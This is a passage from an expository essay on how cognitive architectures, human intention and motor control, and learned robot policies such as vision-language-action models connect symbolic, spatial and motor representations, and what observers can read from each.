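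Two further features of Soar can mislead an observer. The agent can ask Soar to compute a result once or to keep updating it as the scene changes, and a result computed once may be out of date. Soar also copies the scene graph whenever the agent starts a subproblem, so that the agent can imagine moving things without altering its record of the real scene. The cup may be on the table in one graph and on the shelf in another. The tool for viewing scenes shows only the main scene by default, so an observer who relied on it would miss what the agent was imagining.

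Laird explains that keeping the formats apart lets designers optimise each one separately, but requires an interface between them. Soar's interface is unusually easy to read, although it shows only the results of the agent's own queries, which may not include what an observer wants to know.

### CLARION's two levels

CLARION, developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, has subsystems for action, general knowledge, motivation and metacognition. Each has an explicit level of rules and symbols and an implicit level, typically made of neural networks. Both levels may process the same cup at the same time. The network receives features such as the cup's colour and distance and gives every possible action a value, while a rule might be to grasp any full cup from above.

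CLARION can combine the levels by a weighted sum. Suppose the network scores a side grasp 0.8 and a top grasp 0.3, while the rules score them 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the top grasp wins by 0.60 to 0.50. If the network has a weight of 0.7 and the rules 0.3, the side grasp wins by 0.62 to 0.48, and an observer who read only the rules would predict the wrong grasp.

CLARION can also learn rules from its network. When an action chosen by the network succeeds, the explicit level can create a rule for taking the same action in that situation, and later broaden or narrow the rule depending on how well it works. The rule is readable, but it summarises what the network did, not the computation inside it, which may have depended on a feature that the rule leaves out.

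The metacognitive subsystem monitors and adjusts the other subsystems. Sloman's designs also have a separate self-monitoring layer for this. Soar uses its ordinary rules, rather than a separate module, to reason about its own difficulties.

### Conceptual spaces as an intermediate language

The architectures above connect particular pairs of formats. In *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, Lieto, Chella and Frixione instead propose conceptual spaces, an idea from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, as a common language between symbols, neural networks and diagrams. A *conceptual space* has dimensions that stand for qualities such as brightness, weight or pitch. An object is a point in the space, a concept is a region, and the distance between two points measures how different the objects seem. For everyday concepts the region is convex, so any point between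 two cups is also a cup. The centre of the region is the most typical case.

In this scheme, a vision network would supply the cup's point, and the symbol "cup" would name the region that contains it. The main argument for the proposal is that such a space can represent typicality, which logic handles badly. Lieto and colleagues give the example of Pina, a zebra with polka dots. She might score 0.97 as a polka-dot zebra but 0.2 as a zebra. In standard logics with degrees of truth, "A and B" can never score higher than A alone, so these scores are inconsistent. In a conceptual space, polka-dot zebras are in the overlap between the region for zebras and the region for polka-dot things. Pina can be near the centre of the overlap but far from the centre of either region.

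Distances are meaningful only once someone has chosen the dimensions and their weights. Suppose the typical cup is 10 cm high and 8 cm wide, the typical bowl is 6 cm high and 15 cm wide, and the robot sees something 7 cm high and 11 cm wide. Its distance from the cup is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 and from the bowl √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12, so it counts as a bowl. If height differences are halved, the distances become 3.35 and 4.03, and it counts as a cup. An observer can easily read the point and the regions, but also needs to know the weights.

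The proposal also has difficulty with symbolic content such as negation. If "cup" is a convex region, "not a cup" covers everything outside it, an area that is usually not convex. It is also unclear what point or region would represent "no cup is on the shelf". A planner that needs such sentences would have to keep them in its own format.

Lieto and colleagues also suggest that conceptual spaces can make neural networks less opaque. This is plausible for networks whose units each respond to inputs near a stored example, since those units already act as prototypes. For other networks, they concede that the hidden layers are typically hard to interpret and that the dimensions of word embeddings, the vectors that language programs use for words, are essentially meaningless. Someone would still have to work out how a vector maps onto brightness or weight. Later systems learn a shared space from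 data instead of relying on hand-chosen dimensions, but this makes the space itself harder to interpret.

### Shared tokens and separate knowledge bases

Robots can also connect formats without a common language for everything, as Recanati suggested, by tracking which representations refer to the same object. CoSy, a European robotics project of the 2000s, did this in robots with separate subsystems for vision, language and other tasks. When the vision subsystem detected an object, it posted a *proxy*, a short list of features such as "colour: red". The language subsystem posted another proxy for the phrase "the red cup". If the two proxies had compatible features, a binding subsystem joined them in a *union*, which the planner could then use as a symbol for the cup.

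The proxies and unions are easy to inspect, and they show directly which object the robot has matched to the phrase. The image data and the sentence analysis stay in their own subsystems, which can hide the reason for a mistake. If the vision subsystem has identified an object's colour but not its shape, "the red cup" may bind to a red bowl, because an unknown shape doesn't conflict with "cup". The union shows the wrong match, but someone would have to examine the vision subsystem to learn why the shape was missing.

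DIARC, a robot architecture from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory, keeps its knowledge in separate databases. In a version that Scheutz developed with Tom Williams, each database has a "consultant", a program that can list the things described in the database and estimate the probability that one of them has a given property. To interpret "the red cup in the kitchen", the language component queries one consultant about colour and another about location. Suppose they estimate that cup A is red with probability 0.9 and in the kitchen with probability 0.5, and that cup B is red with probability 0.6 and in the kitchen with probability 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.45 for A and 0.54 for B, so the robot chooses B.

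A consultant can use a map, a set of sentences or a neural network, and an engineer can replace one with another without changing the language component. So an observer who sees only the 0.9 can't tell what kind of representation produced it. The final 0.54 also doesn't show whether the robot was less sure of the colour or the place. Multiplication is valid only if the judgements are independent, and they may not be if poor light in the kitchen makes the colours harder to see.

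### Choosing and coordinating formats

In all these designs, the designer makes most of the decisions about which format to use for what. Peebles and Cheng made this their main criticism in 2017, during a debate about a "standard model of the mind" that would set out what the leading architectures have in common. In their example, two circles of radius 2/3 are centred on opposite corners of a square with sides of 1 unit, and the task is to work out whether the circles overlap, touch or stay apart.

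Some people calculate that the corners are √2 ≈ 1.414 apart and the radii add up to 1.333, so the circles miss each other by about 0.08. Others picture the circles, and often get it wrong because the gap is too small to imagine reliably. People can also start with a picture, realise that it isn't precise enough, and switch to calculation.

Peebles and Cheng argued that a model of the mind needs separate formats for different senses, and alternative representations within a single sense, since the same problem can be solved by Pythagoras' theorem or by integral calculus. It also needs processes that select, monitor, switch and integrate formats, and knowledge about the formats, such as how precise a mental image is. They judged that existing architectures could meet few of these requirements. ACT-R could rotate an imagined object, for example, but only with mechanisms that modellers had added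 for the purpose.

Soar now has separate symbolic and spatial formats, although Laird calls its memory for images experimental, and its agents can change format in the middle of a problem. If an agent's rules don't determine which way to move the arm, Soar registers an impasse and starts a subproblem, in which the agent can imagine each movement and check for collisions. Soar can then store the result as a new rule, so that the agent doesn't need imagery the next time. But the agent tries imagery only if it has rules that propose it, and a programmer usually writes those rules. Soar agents have learned by trial and error when to consult their memory of past events, and they might learn when to use imagery in the same way. That would give them a preference for one format over another, but not the knowledge that an image is too imprecise for a gap of 0.08.

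*Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) objects that Soar doesn't specify how different representations of one concept interact when they conflict. For example, an agent might represent cups in general as having handles but also remember several cups without them. Nothing in the architecture determines which representation the agent should use to decide whether a new object without a handle is a cup.

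ACT-R has changed less in this respect. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) still lists two kinds of knowledge in ACT-R, facts and rules. Laird describes metacognition in ACT-R as relatively unexplored and suggests giving rules access to a chunk's activation as a sign of confidence. This would help an agent judge how much to trust a particular memory, but not decide whether to calculate or imagine.

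Some recent designs put large language models inside the modules. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) built a system inspired by ACT-R that simulates how people use a desktop computer. Its modules pass each other structured records of what the simulated user has noticed, remembers and intends, and a researcher can edit a record and follow the effects. With an empty memory, the simulated user closed a window by clicking its close button. When the researchers added a memory of the shortcut Alt+F4, it used the shortcut instead. This demonstration had only one run per condition. In a larger test, COGENT exactly matched 59.8% of recorded human actions, compared with 53.7% for a simpler agent that used the same language model.

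COGENT's modules run in a fixed cycle, so it doesn't answer the criticism about choosing formats. It also shows that a module's readable interface can leave out some of what affects the module's behaviour. Chi and colleagues point out that even when the explicit memory is empty, the language model's training still influences how it interprets the screen. A simulated user may therefore recognise an icon that appears nowhere in its memory records.

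## How intentions reach the motor system in people

When a person decides to put a red cup on a shelf, dozens of muscles have to contract in the right order, though the decision doesn't specify any of them. A robot's designers can choose what message passes from the planner to the arm, but nobody designed the corresponding interface in people, so philosophers and psychologists have to infer how it works from behaviour and brain activity.

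In this debate an *intention* is a commitment to a plan of action. People reason with their intentions, so someone who intends to put the cup on the shelf will look for a free space there and won't also plan to leave the cup in the sink. Motor representations specify movements or their outcomes in the form that the body's control system uses.

### Evidence for a separate motor format

Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that some motor representations specify goals, as intentions do, rather than only movements of joints and muscles. For example, a person closes the hand to grasp an object with ordinary pliers but opens it with reverse pliers, which shut when the handles move apart. Experiments with monkeys and people suggest that some activity in the motor system correlates with the grasp, whichever way the hand moves.

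They argue that this activity has its own format, based on how people perform when they imagine acting. Imagining an action "from the inside" takes about as long as performing it, and imagining grasping a cup takes more effort if its handle is at an awkward angle. Merely supposing something has no such limits, since anyone can suppose that their arms are much longer than they are.

In a more telling experiment, people judge whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand. They are less accurate when the pictured position would be awkward for a real hand, but rotated letters produce no such effect. The difference in content between hands and letters is unlikely to explain this, because people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, did not show the same contrast when they made the same judgements about the same pictures.

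That experiment separates motor representations from visual ones. The claim that intentions are propositional rests on other grounds, mainly their role in reasoning and what people can intend. For example, someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having chosen the bridges. Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, objects that this doesn't establish a sentence-like format, because Venn diagrams can express as much as a simple part of predicate logic. The claim about the format of intentions is therefore less secure than the claim about motor representations.

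### The interface problem

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's *interface problem* can be set out in five premises:

1. Intentions specify outcomes.
2. Some motor representations also specify outcomes.
3. Many actions depend on both, and the outcomes they specify match too often for chance.
4. Intentions have a propositional format and motor representations have a motor format.
5. A reliable link between contents in different formats requires translation, and nobody knows of a translation process that links these two.

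The problem is how to explain the matches in premise 3 if premises 4 and 5 are true. Two outcomes match if one would normally cause the other or make up all or part of it. Reaching for, gripping and lifting the cup therefore match the intention to put it on the shelf, but gripping the plate beside it does not.

A common cause can't explain all the matches between intentions and motor representations. The two would match if the sight of a cup always triggered both an intention to grasp it and a motor representation of grasping, but people often see cups without intending to pick them up, and they form many intentions about things they can't see.

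Butterfill's *Twin Interface Problems* states the difficulty more cautiously. It assumes only that no process of reasoning combines intentions with motor representations, and gives a difference in format as a possible reason. On this version, the matches between intentions and motor representations would need explaining even if their formats turned out to be alike.

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump showed that people may have little access to the details of their own skilled movements. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) describes their experiment with typists who averaged 68 words a minute. On cue, the typists typed either a whole four-letter word or only the letters that one hand normally types. For "cups", the left hand would type *c* and *s* and the right hand *u* and *p*. The one-hand instruction made the typists much slower and less accurate.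 Logan and Crump concluded that typists don't know which hand types which letter, although they hit the right keys several times a second.

This is good evidence of limited access, but it doesn't show that the hidden information has a different format. A computer program can call a subroutine that returns keystrokes without having access to the subroutine's table of which hand types each letter, even if both are written in the same language. Stopping half of a well-practised sequence might also slow a typist who knew which hand types every letter.

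### Pointing to a movement

Butterfill and Sinigaglia try to solve the problem without translation. When someone points to a line on a map and says "Follow this route!", the words *defer* to the map, which determines the route they refer to. Similarly, they suggest, an intention can contain a concept that refers to an action by deferring to a motor representation of it. A surgeon might imagine several ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, find one that works, and think "Do that!" The motor representation active during the imagining determines what "that" means, so the intention can't specify a different grip from the movement.

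Experience links intentions to the motor system. A person has to perform or imagine an action to acquire the concept of it, but can later use the concept without repeating the experience, just as someone can think about a route after putting the map away. Butterfill and Sinigaglia extend the proposal to the objects people act on, because seeing a mug sometimes activates a motor representation of its handle's shape and position.

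Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) object in *Intentions* that the proposal assumes what it should explain. A person who points to a line on a map has to know which line is the right one, and an intention likewise has to pick out the right motor representation. That choice seems to require comparing representations across formats, which is the translation the proposal was supposed to avoid.

The surgeon's case suggests a reply, which is that a motor representation is already active and shapes the experience of imagining the grip, so the surgeon doesn't search a store of them for one that fits a description. That may explain how the concept gets its meaning, but not how the surgeon's decision the next morning, with no tweezers in hand, reactivates the same motor representation. Deferral ensures that the two states would agree about the action, but it doesn't explain what causes the movement.

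Deferral would also limit what an observer could learn from an intention alone. Someone who could read the surgeon's "Do that!" in full would still need to read the motor representation to know which grip it referred to.

### Action concepts and motor schemas

Mylopoulos and Pacherie propose an intermediate state between intention and movement, the *motor schema*, which is a lasting outline of a type of action with some values left open. A schema for reaching might leave open the hand's distance from the target, the speed of approach, and the angles of the elbow and upper arm. An *executable action concept* is a concept of an action that the person can perform, and it is linked to a motor schema. Someone who has watched a lot of figure skating may have a concept of a triple salchow, a jump with three turns, but only a skater who can do the jump has an executable concept of it.

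On this account, the intention to grasp the cup contains an executable concept of grasping, which activates the schema. Attention to the cup supplies its position, size and shape, which the motor system uses to fill in the schema's open values. The intention narrows the range of possible movements without determining every detail. People form the link between concept and schema when they learn the action.

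What people remember about an object can influence such values. In a study that Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe, McIntosh and Lashley used two brands of matchbox familiar in Britain, one 25% larger than the other, and made replicas with the sizes swapped. People opened their hand wider for a shrunken replica of the larger brand than for a normal box of the smaller brand, although the two boxes were the same size.

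Shepherd objects that the concept belongs to reasoning and the schema to movement, so the link between them is what needs explaining. In the lecture notes *Mylopoulos and Pacherie’s Proposal*, Butterfill similarly suspects that an executable concept is a ready-made solution, and considers the reply that the link is a simple association. If a child repeatedly thinks of grasping while grasping, the thought may come to activate the schema without anything comparing their contents. But Butterfill adds that intention and movement have to keep matching as circumstances change during the action, and that there are too many possible targets for each to have its own association.

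Christensen thinks associations are too limited even for ways of acting, because they link only existing states, while skilled people fluently do things they have never done before. Someone who knows 10 actions, 100 objects and 5 manners of acting, such as gently or with the left hand, can form 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 different intentions. Learning a separate association for each intention would take far too long, but learning 115, one for each action, object and manner, would be manageable if the person also had a procedure for combining them.

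Motor schemas can supply some of this flexibility, because one schema with open values covers many movements. Attention can supply the cup's position without words. But if somebody says "hold it by the rim, it's hot", where the fingers go depends partly on what the sentence means. Christensen would count a systematic procedure for getting from that meaning to a finger position as translation. Mylopoulos and Pacherie deny that their account needs translation, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as translation.

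### Aiming away from the target

Experiments on *visuomotor rotation* show how a conscious plan and automatic learning can diverge. Participants move a stylus towards targets on a screen without seeing their hand, and a cursor shows where the hand has gone. The experimenter then rotates the cursor's motion, often by 45°, so that a movement straight at the target sends the cursor to one side. People normally learn to compensate over many attempts without needing to work out a rule.

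As Shepherd describes their study, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer let participants make a few reaches with rotated feedback and then explained the rotation. Possible targets stood at 45° intervals around a circle, so participants could cancel the rotation by aiming at the target next to the intended one. They saw only where the cursor ended up, not its path. They corrected for the rotation at once, but over the study's 80 trials their reaches drifted away from where they were aiming, although they knew the right strategy.

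Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry extended the experiment to 320 trials. The drift appeared again, but participants had time to counteract it, and by the end they had almost eliminated the error. Some said afterwards that they had deliberately changed their aim.

The drift makes sense if two processes learn from different errors. *Performance error* is the distance between the target and where the cursor lands. *Sensory prediction error* is the distance between the feedback a person expects and the feedback they get. In the table, the target is at 0°, angles are measured clockwise, and the screen turns the cursor 45° anticlockwise. The motor system is assumed to expect the cursor to land wherever the person aims. The 10° of adaptation is an invented figure.

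| Stage | Aim | Hand | Cursor | Performance error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person adopts the strategy | 45° | 45° | 0° | 0° | 45° |
| The motor system has adapted by 10° | 45° | 55° | 10° | 10° | 35° |
| The person changes the aim | 35° | 45° | 0° | 0° | 35° |

In the first row, the cursor hits the target, so the person has no reason to change anything. But the cursor lands 45° from where the person aimed, and the motor system adapts to reduce this prediction error. The adaptation pushes the hand past the aim and the cursor off the target. Changing the aim corrects the miss but leaves most of the prediction error, so adaptation can continue and the person may have to adjust again. McDougle, Ivry and Taylor, in a review that Shepherd cites, conclude that this implicit learning does not depend on whether the action succeeds.

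Day and colleagues found that implicit learning was centred on where people aimed rather than where their hands went. They asked participants to report their aim before each movement, and mixed in test trials without landmarks or feedback, in which participants had to aim straight at a target. They measured implicit learning as the difference between the target and the movement on these trials. It was largest in the direction where each participant had aimed most often, and smaller in directions further away. So the conscious aim affects the automatic process, even though that process can undo the aim's success.

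These results could all arise without a difference in format. The table uses ordinary angles for both the aim and the adaptation, and the drift still appears. Two processes that shared a single code would diverge in the same way if one learned from performance error and the other from prediction error. The results of Day and colleagues show that the motor system receives the direction of aim in some usable form, but not whether the intention already had that form or had to be converted. A more direct test of format would make some reaches physically awkward and see whether choosing the aim also becomes harder, as happens with the pictures of hands.

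The experiments show the risk of reading only one of the two states. In the second row, an observer who knew that the person was aiming 45° clockwise but didn't know about the adaptation would be wrong about the hand's direction by 10°.

### Intentions in two formats

Shepherd draws a stronger conclusion from these experiments. The aim comes from deliberate reasoning, and it also sets the expectations that drive adaptation. To explain this, Shepherd argues that an intention can have propositional and motor contents at once. The propositional part is used in reasoning, and the motor part specifies the direction in a form the motor system can use directly. An intention about next year may need no motor part, and a well-practised action may work by something like deferral.

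Shepherd also cites the rotation experiments as evidence against deferral, because participants override what their motor system has learned. However, they override it only when choosing where to aim, and could still defer to a motor representation for how to make the reach.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie doubt that the results favour a single state with two formats over two separate, closely coordinated states. They point out that Shepherd allows that learning can link the thought of grasping a mug to the right schema, and ask why a similar link wouldn't explain the aiming results. Shepherd could answer that participants followed the strategy successfully on the first attempt, before repetition could have built a link. But reaching was already familiar to them, and a schema with an open value for direction would only have needed a new value.

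A further objection is that motor representations are inaccessible to consciousness, so deliberate reasoning couldn't put them into an intention. In an experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, the target sometimes moved while people were reaching for it. They corrected the reach without difficulty but didn't notice the target's movement until almost half a second after it happened. Shepherd replies that such results concern rapid corrections during a movement and don't rule out access beforehand, when a person may have plenty of time. People seem to have this access when they imagine acting. Mylopoulos and Pacherie respond that what people experience then may be only how the movement feels, and no experiment has clearly separated this feeling from access to motor representations.

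Even if intentions have both kinds of content, something has to keep the two in agreement. Shepherd accepts this, but replies that every theory of the mind has to explain how people combine information in different formats. People may learn to form concepts of parts of their motor representations, such as the amount of effort in a movement, and then reason with those concepts. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal depend on translation between formats. Christensen points out that if such translation is available, a purely propositional intention could guide movement too.

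In *Solving the Interface Problem Without Translation*, Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani place the overlap in the concepts from which people build intentions. They argue that executable action concepts are in a motor format. The intention to grasp the cup would then resemble a sentence with a drawing in place of the verb, and the motor system could use the action concept without translating it. In support, brain-imaging studies have found activity in motor areas when people hear or read about actions.

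That activity might only be a by-product of understanding the words. Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani's supporters can point out that Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, can also impair the processing of action verbs, as one would expect if the motor system helps people understand them. But the skating fan understands "triple salchow" without being able to do one, so at least some action concepts don't depend on that ability. A shared format for the verb would also solve only part of the problem, because "cup", "shelf" and "not until Tuesday" presumably aren't in a motor format but still have to affect which object the hand reaches for and when.

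### Allowing translation

Christensen rejects premise 5. Butterfill and Sinigaglia set translation aside because nothing was known about it, which Christensen considers an equally good reason to investigate it. Researchers on motor control have long assumed that the brain translates intentions into motor representations, without meaning that the two have the same content. Christensen calls translation *narrow* if it preserves content, as translating a sentence into French does, and *broad* if it produces a different but suitably related content. The intention to put the cup on the shelf specifies no grip, so getting from it to a suitable grip takes broad translation.

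Evidence also suggests that thought and movement control are less separate than the problem implies. A patient known as DF had damage to the part of the visual system that supports object recognition. She could grasp objects with normal skill but had difficulty choosing the useful part to grasp, such as a handle. In an experiment by Weigelt and colleagues, people opened drawers and turned over cups while memorising letters on the undersides, and the movements worsened their memory for the letters. Planning the movements therefore seems to have used some of the same limited memory as conscious thought.

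Christensen argues that a translator needs to handle only intentions that a person can carry out fluently, and that children can build it up from very simple actions. This answers the objection that a translator would need too many resources, because it would have to understand everything a person can think and everything the body can do. The brain can also divide the work into steps. A speaker goes from an idea to a sentence, then to words, sounds and movements of the mouth, and each step is much smaller than a single step from idea to muscles would be.

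Experiments with owls show that a brain can keep two kinds of representation aligned. Eric Knudsen fitted young owls with spectacles that shifted their visual field. The owls misjudged locations at first but became accurate again over several weeks. The places from which sounds activated particular neurons shifted by a corresponding amount, because the visual map served as a template for the auditory one.

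The owls are a favourable case because sight and hearing both represent directions in space, so one map can correct the other point by point. A sentence about a cup has no such obvious correspondence with a set of finger positions. Christensen's account shows that translation is possible and not unreasonably demanding, and that it handles new combinations better than associations do. The account does not yet specify the steps that lead from a particular intention to a particular movement. Robot engineers have to choose these steps when they connect a planner to a controller.

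### Intending to do something

Yair Levy's *The do-able solution to the interface problem* (2025) challenges premise 4 by questioning whether intentions are propositional. Most philosophers treat an intention as an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as *that I will put the cup on the shelf*. A minority hold that people intend acts, or "do-ables", such as *to put the cup on the shelf*. Levy argues that the best reason for the minority view also explains away the interface problem, because the problem depends on treating intentions as propositional.

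Ordinary language gives some support to the do-ables view, which holds that we intend actions rather than propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I intend that the cup be on the shelf" can become "I intend to bring it about that the cup is on the shelf", but that rephrasing every "intend to" as an "intend that" is harder. Lucy Campbell's *Propositionalism about intention* argues that the do-ables view should be the default and that its opponents have not met the burden of proof.

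The objection is that this claim is about content, whereas premise 4 is about format. "To put the cup on the shelf" isn't true or false, but it still has parts that a person can recombine, as in "to put the plate on the shelf", and it has to work together with beliefs about which shelves are full. A sentence-like code would serve those purposes well. Levy's defenders can reply that the propositional content of intentions was a main reason for assigning them a propositional format, so anyone who gives up the claim about content needs new grounds for the claim about format. This reply weakens the argument for premise 4 but doesn't show that intentions have a motor format. Butterfill's cautious version of the problem also remains, because it assumes only that reasoning doesn't combine intentions with motor representations.

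## How learned robots pass plans to motor control

Nobody knows in detail which steps lead from a person's intention to a movement, whereas engineers can record every step in a robot. But most recent robot controllers learn from demonstrations, so engineers choose what kind of message a planner sends to the arm, and training determines how the arm responds.

### From camera image to motor command

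A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots. The model then doesn't need the robot recordings to learn what a cup looks like.

The company Physical Intelligence has released a series of these models, from π0 in October 2024 to π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how the newest one works. Given the instruction to put the red cup on the shelf, it would go through these steps:

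1. Up to four cameras supply images, including some from the last few seconds. An encoder turns the images and the robot's joint angles into vectors.
2. The *backbone*, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, combines these vectors with the words of the instruction.
3. A smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the backbone's activity to produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands. The chunk has 50 commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots.
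4. A simple controller moves the joints to each commanded position in turn. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

The model works in chunks because it is too slow to choose each command separately. Each command lasts 20 milliseconds, but the model needs between 38 and 127 milliseconds to produce a chunk. In the slowest case, the arm carries out about six more commands from the old chunk while the model produces the new one. Ai and colleagues simulated such delays in training so that each chunk would continue smoothly from the last. The drawback of chunks is that if someone nudges the cup, the arm may keep reaching for the cup's old position for about half a second.

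The action expert uses *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into commands in a few steps. In training, as *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out for a similar model, the network receives a mixture of a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated chunk). The network learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the chunk, A − ε. Suppose the demonstrated elbow angle is 80° and the random starting number is −40. The direction is then 120, and five equal steps lead through −16, 8, 32 and 56 to 80.

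The random start is useful when demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators reached around a bowl on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would steer the hand into the bowl. With flow matching, some starting numbers lead to the left route and others to the right.

### A high-level and a low-level policy

A *policy* is a rule, here a neural network, that selects what a robot does. One policy can go straight from instruction to action chunk, but long tasks also require decisions about what to do next. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, describe the usual way to divide the work. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal *g* from the instruction *l* and the observation *o*, and a low-level policy then chooses actions *a* from *g* and *o*:

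π(g, a | o, l) = π_high(g | o, l) × π_low(a | o, g)

If the high-level policy chooses "pick up the red cup" with probability 0.9, and the low-level policy then grasps the cup from above with probability 0.7, the probability of both is 0.63.

In this formula, the instruction affects the movement only through *g*. If the instruction specifies the red cup but the subgoal is "pick up the cup", the low-level policy has no basis for choosing between a red cup and a blue one. π0.7 avoids this problem by also giving the low-level policy the original instruction, along with the desired speed and quality of the work. As a result, an observer who reads only the subgoal misses some of the information that guides the arm.

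The low-level policy may also ignore the subgoal. If robots in the training data always did the same thing in a given scene, the network can learn to act on the image alone. Engineers therefore have to test separately whether a robot's actions match its stated subtask.

Designers have tried several forms for *g*. If the next step is to grasp the red cup, the message might be:

| Form of *g* | Example | What the low-level policy still has to determine |
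|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Pick up the red cup" | Where the cup is and how to approach and grip it |
| Annotated image | The current camera image with a crosshair on the cup | How to approach and grip it |
| Future image | A generated picture of the gripper closed around the cup | Which movements lead there, and which details of the picture matter |
| Waypoints | "Move from [212, 148] to [260, 95]", in pixels | How far away the points are and how to grip the cup |
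| Latent vectors | Lists of numbers from the backbone | Impossible to tell from the numbers alone |

### Sentences

Since π0.5, the high-level part of Physical Intelligence's models has written the next step as a short sentence, such as "open the fridge door". To train it, engineers divide demonstration videos into segments and label each with a sentence, often with the help of another AI model.

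A sentence can also record what the robot has already done. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) added a running written summary to π0.5. The high-level model can revise the summary and the subtask before each chunk of 30 commands. On a simulated package-sorting task, the average share of stages completed rose from 41.7% to 63.9%. On another task, π0.5 without the summary picked up a radio and put it down without pressing the button. With the summary, the model kept the button press as its next step, but its success rate at pressing it rose only from 0% to 10%. Xu and colleagues conclude that language helps determine what to do, but not how to make a movement that depends on precise contact.

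Written records are particularly useful for facts that cameras can't detect. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a robot fry tomatoes and eggs. Adding salt hardly changes the image, so policies without a record tended to salt the food repeatedly or not at all. Recording the seasoning let the policy tell whether it had already added salt.

Cai and colleagues' high-level policy can also compare several candidate sentences before choosing one. A second network predicts the image each subtask would lead to, and a third scores the result. The robot made milk tea in 7 of 10 trials with this search and 5 of 10 without it, but the difference is too small to be sure that the search helped.

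A person can read the whole subtask and can also write it. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through loading an air fryer, a task they had collected no robot data for. They then trained a high-level policy on these spoken instructions, and it did about as well as the person giving them. But "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where to hold the handle, and a more detailed sentence helps only if the low-level policy has learned to follow it.

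### Marks and waypoints

*VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the plan on the camera image. A vision-language model names the object to pick up and the place to put it, and a second network finds both in the overhead view. The system then marks the object with a crosshair and the place with a box. The low-level policy receives the marked image and the original, so it doesn't have to work out which object "the red cup" refers to. If the vision-language model has chosen a red bowl by mistake, a person can see the crosshair on the bowl.

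To save computation, the planner updates the marks only when the gripper opens or closes, since this usually means a step has ended. However, a robot may push a drawer shut without moving its gripper, which would leave the old marks in place.

Wang and colleagues also trained the low-level policy to output the coordinates of the marks, so that it would learn to use them. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 trials each, average success rose from 48.8% to 53.8%. Success fell in two of the five task groups, those where the object started on a tray or a plate. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the extra training.

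Waypoints also specify part of the movement. Chen and colleagues trained low-level policies to follow many kinds of written command, including subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", single points, and paths for the gripper. Points and paths use pixel coordinates, so a planner can direct the gripper to an object whose name the policy has never learned. Other AI models produced nearly 2 million of these commands from recordings that originally had about 38,000 task labels.

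Chen and colleagues tested what the commands could achieve by having a person act as the planner, who could change the command at most once every two seconds. When the person could use any kind of command, the robot succeeded at nearly every task. When the person could use only one kind, points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and simple motions for instructions about spatial relations. Subtask sentences were reliable for familiar steps but did not give the best result in any category.

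In one example, a robot reached for a vegetable instead of a hammer, and an AI planner directed it right and up towards the hammer's handle. A planner that can send only subtasks may detect the same mistake, but it can only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot is likely to go wrong again.

A person can check a path by drawing it on the camera image. But a pixel specifies only a direction from the camera, so a path that appears to reach the cup might end 20 cm in front of it.

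### Pictures of the future

Pictures can show details that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of the gripper or the folds in a shirt. In π0.7, a separate image generator uses the current camera views and the subtask to produce pictures of how the scene should look soon afterwards. It learns from video segments, with the last frame of each segment as the target. The low-level policy trains on both real future frames and generated pictures, because generated pictures contain errors that real ones don't.

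The system replaces the pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Generating a new set takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors. In that time, a robot that runs at 50 commands a second carries out about 62 commands, guided by the old pictures and newer camera images.

The pictures helped when an instruction went against the training data. Robots in the data had moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, which π0.7 could do only with the pictures. With pictures, it also succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. Ten experienced operators who had never folded shirts with that robot succeeded 80.6% of the time when they controlled it remotely. In general, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% on new ones.

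*Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) describes DreamCan, whose planner sends the low-level policy only pictures. The main difficulty is choosing which moments to show. A picture of the scene a moment from now is of little use, but the robot may not be able to reach a scene far in the future. DreamCan therefore selects training examples that make progress on the task and are easy to reach from one another. It measures *reachability* as roughly 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps in a good route.

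In one demonstration, a gripper picked up a nut at step 101, dropped it at step 107 and picked it up again at step 208. If reachability depended only on elapsed time, the reachability of the second grasp from the first would be 0.95¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.004. The network estimated 0.80, which corresponds to about four steps, because the scene looked almost the same at both grasps. DreamCan can therefore learn from a clumsy demonstration without copying the detour.

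A person can notice an impossible plan, such as one in which a block disappears, in a generated picture, but will find it harder to tell which details matter. A picture of a cup on a shelf shows the cup in one exact position, even if any free space would do.

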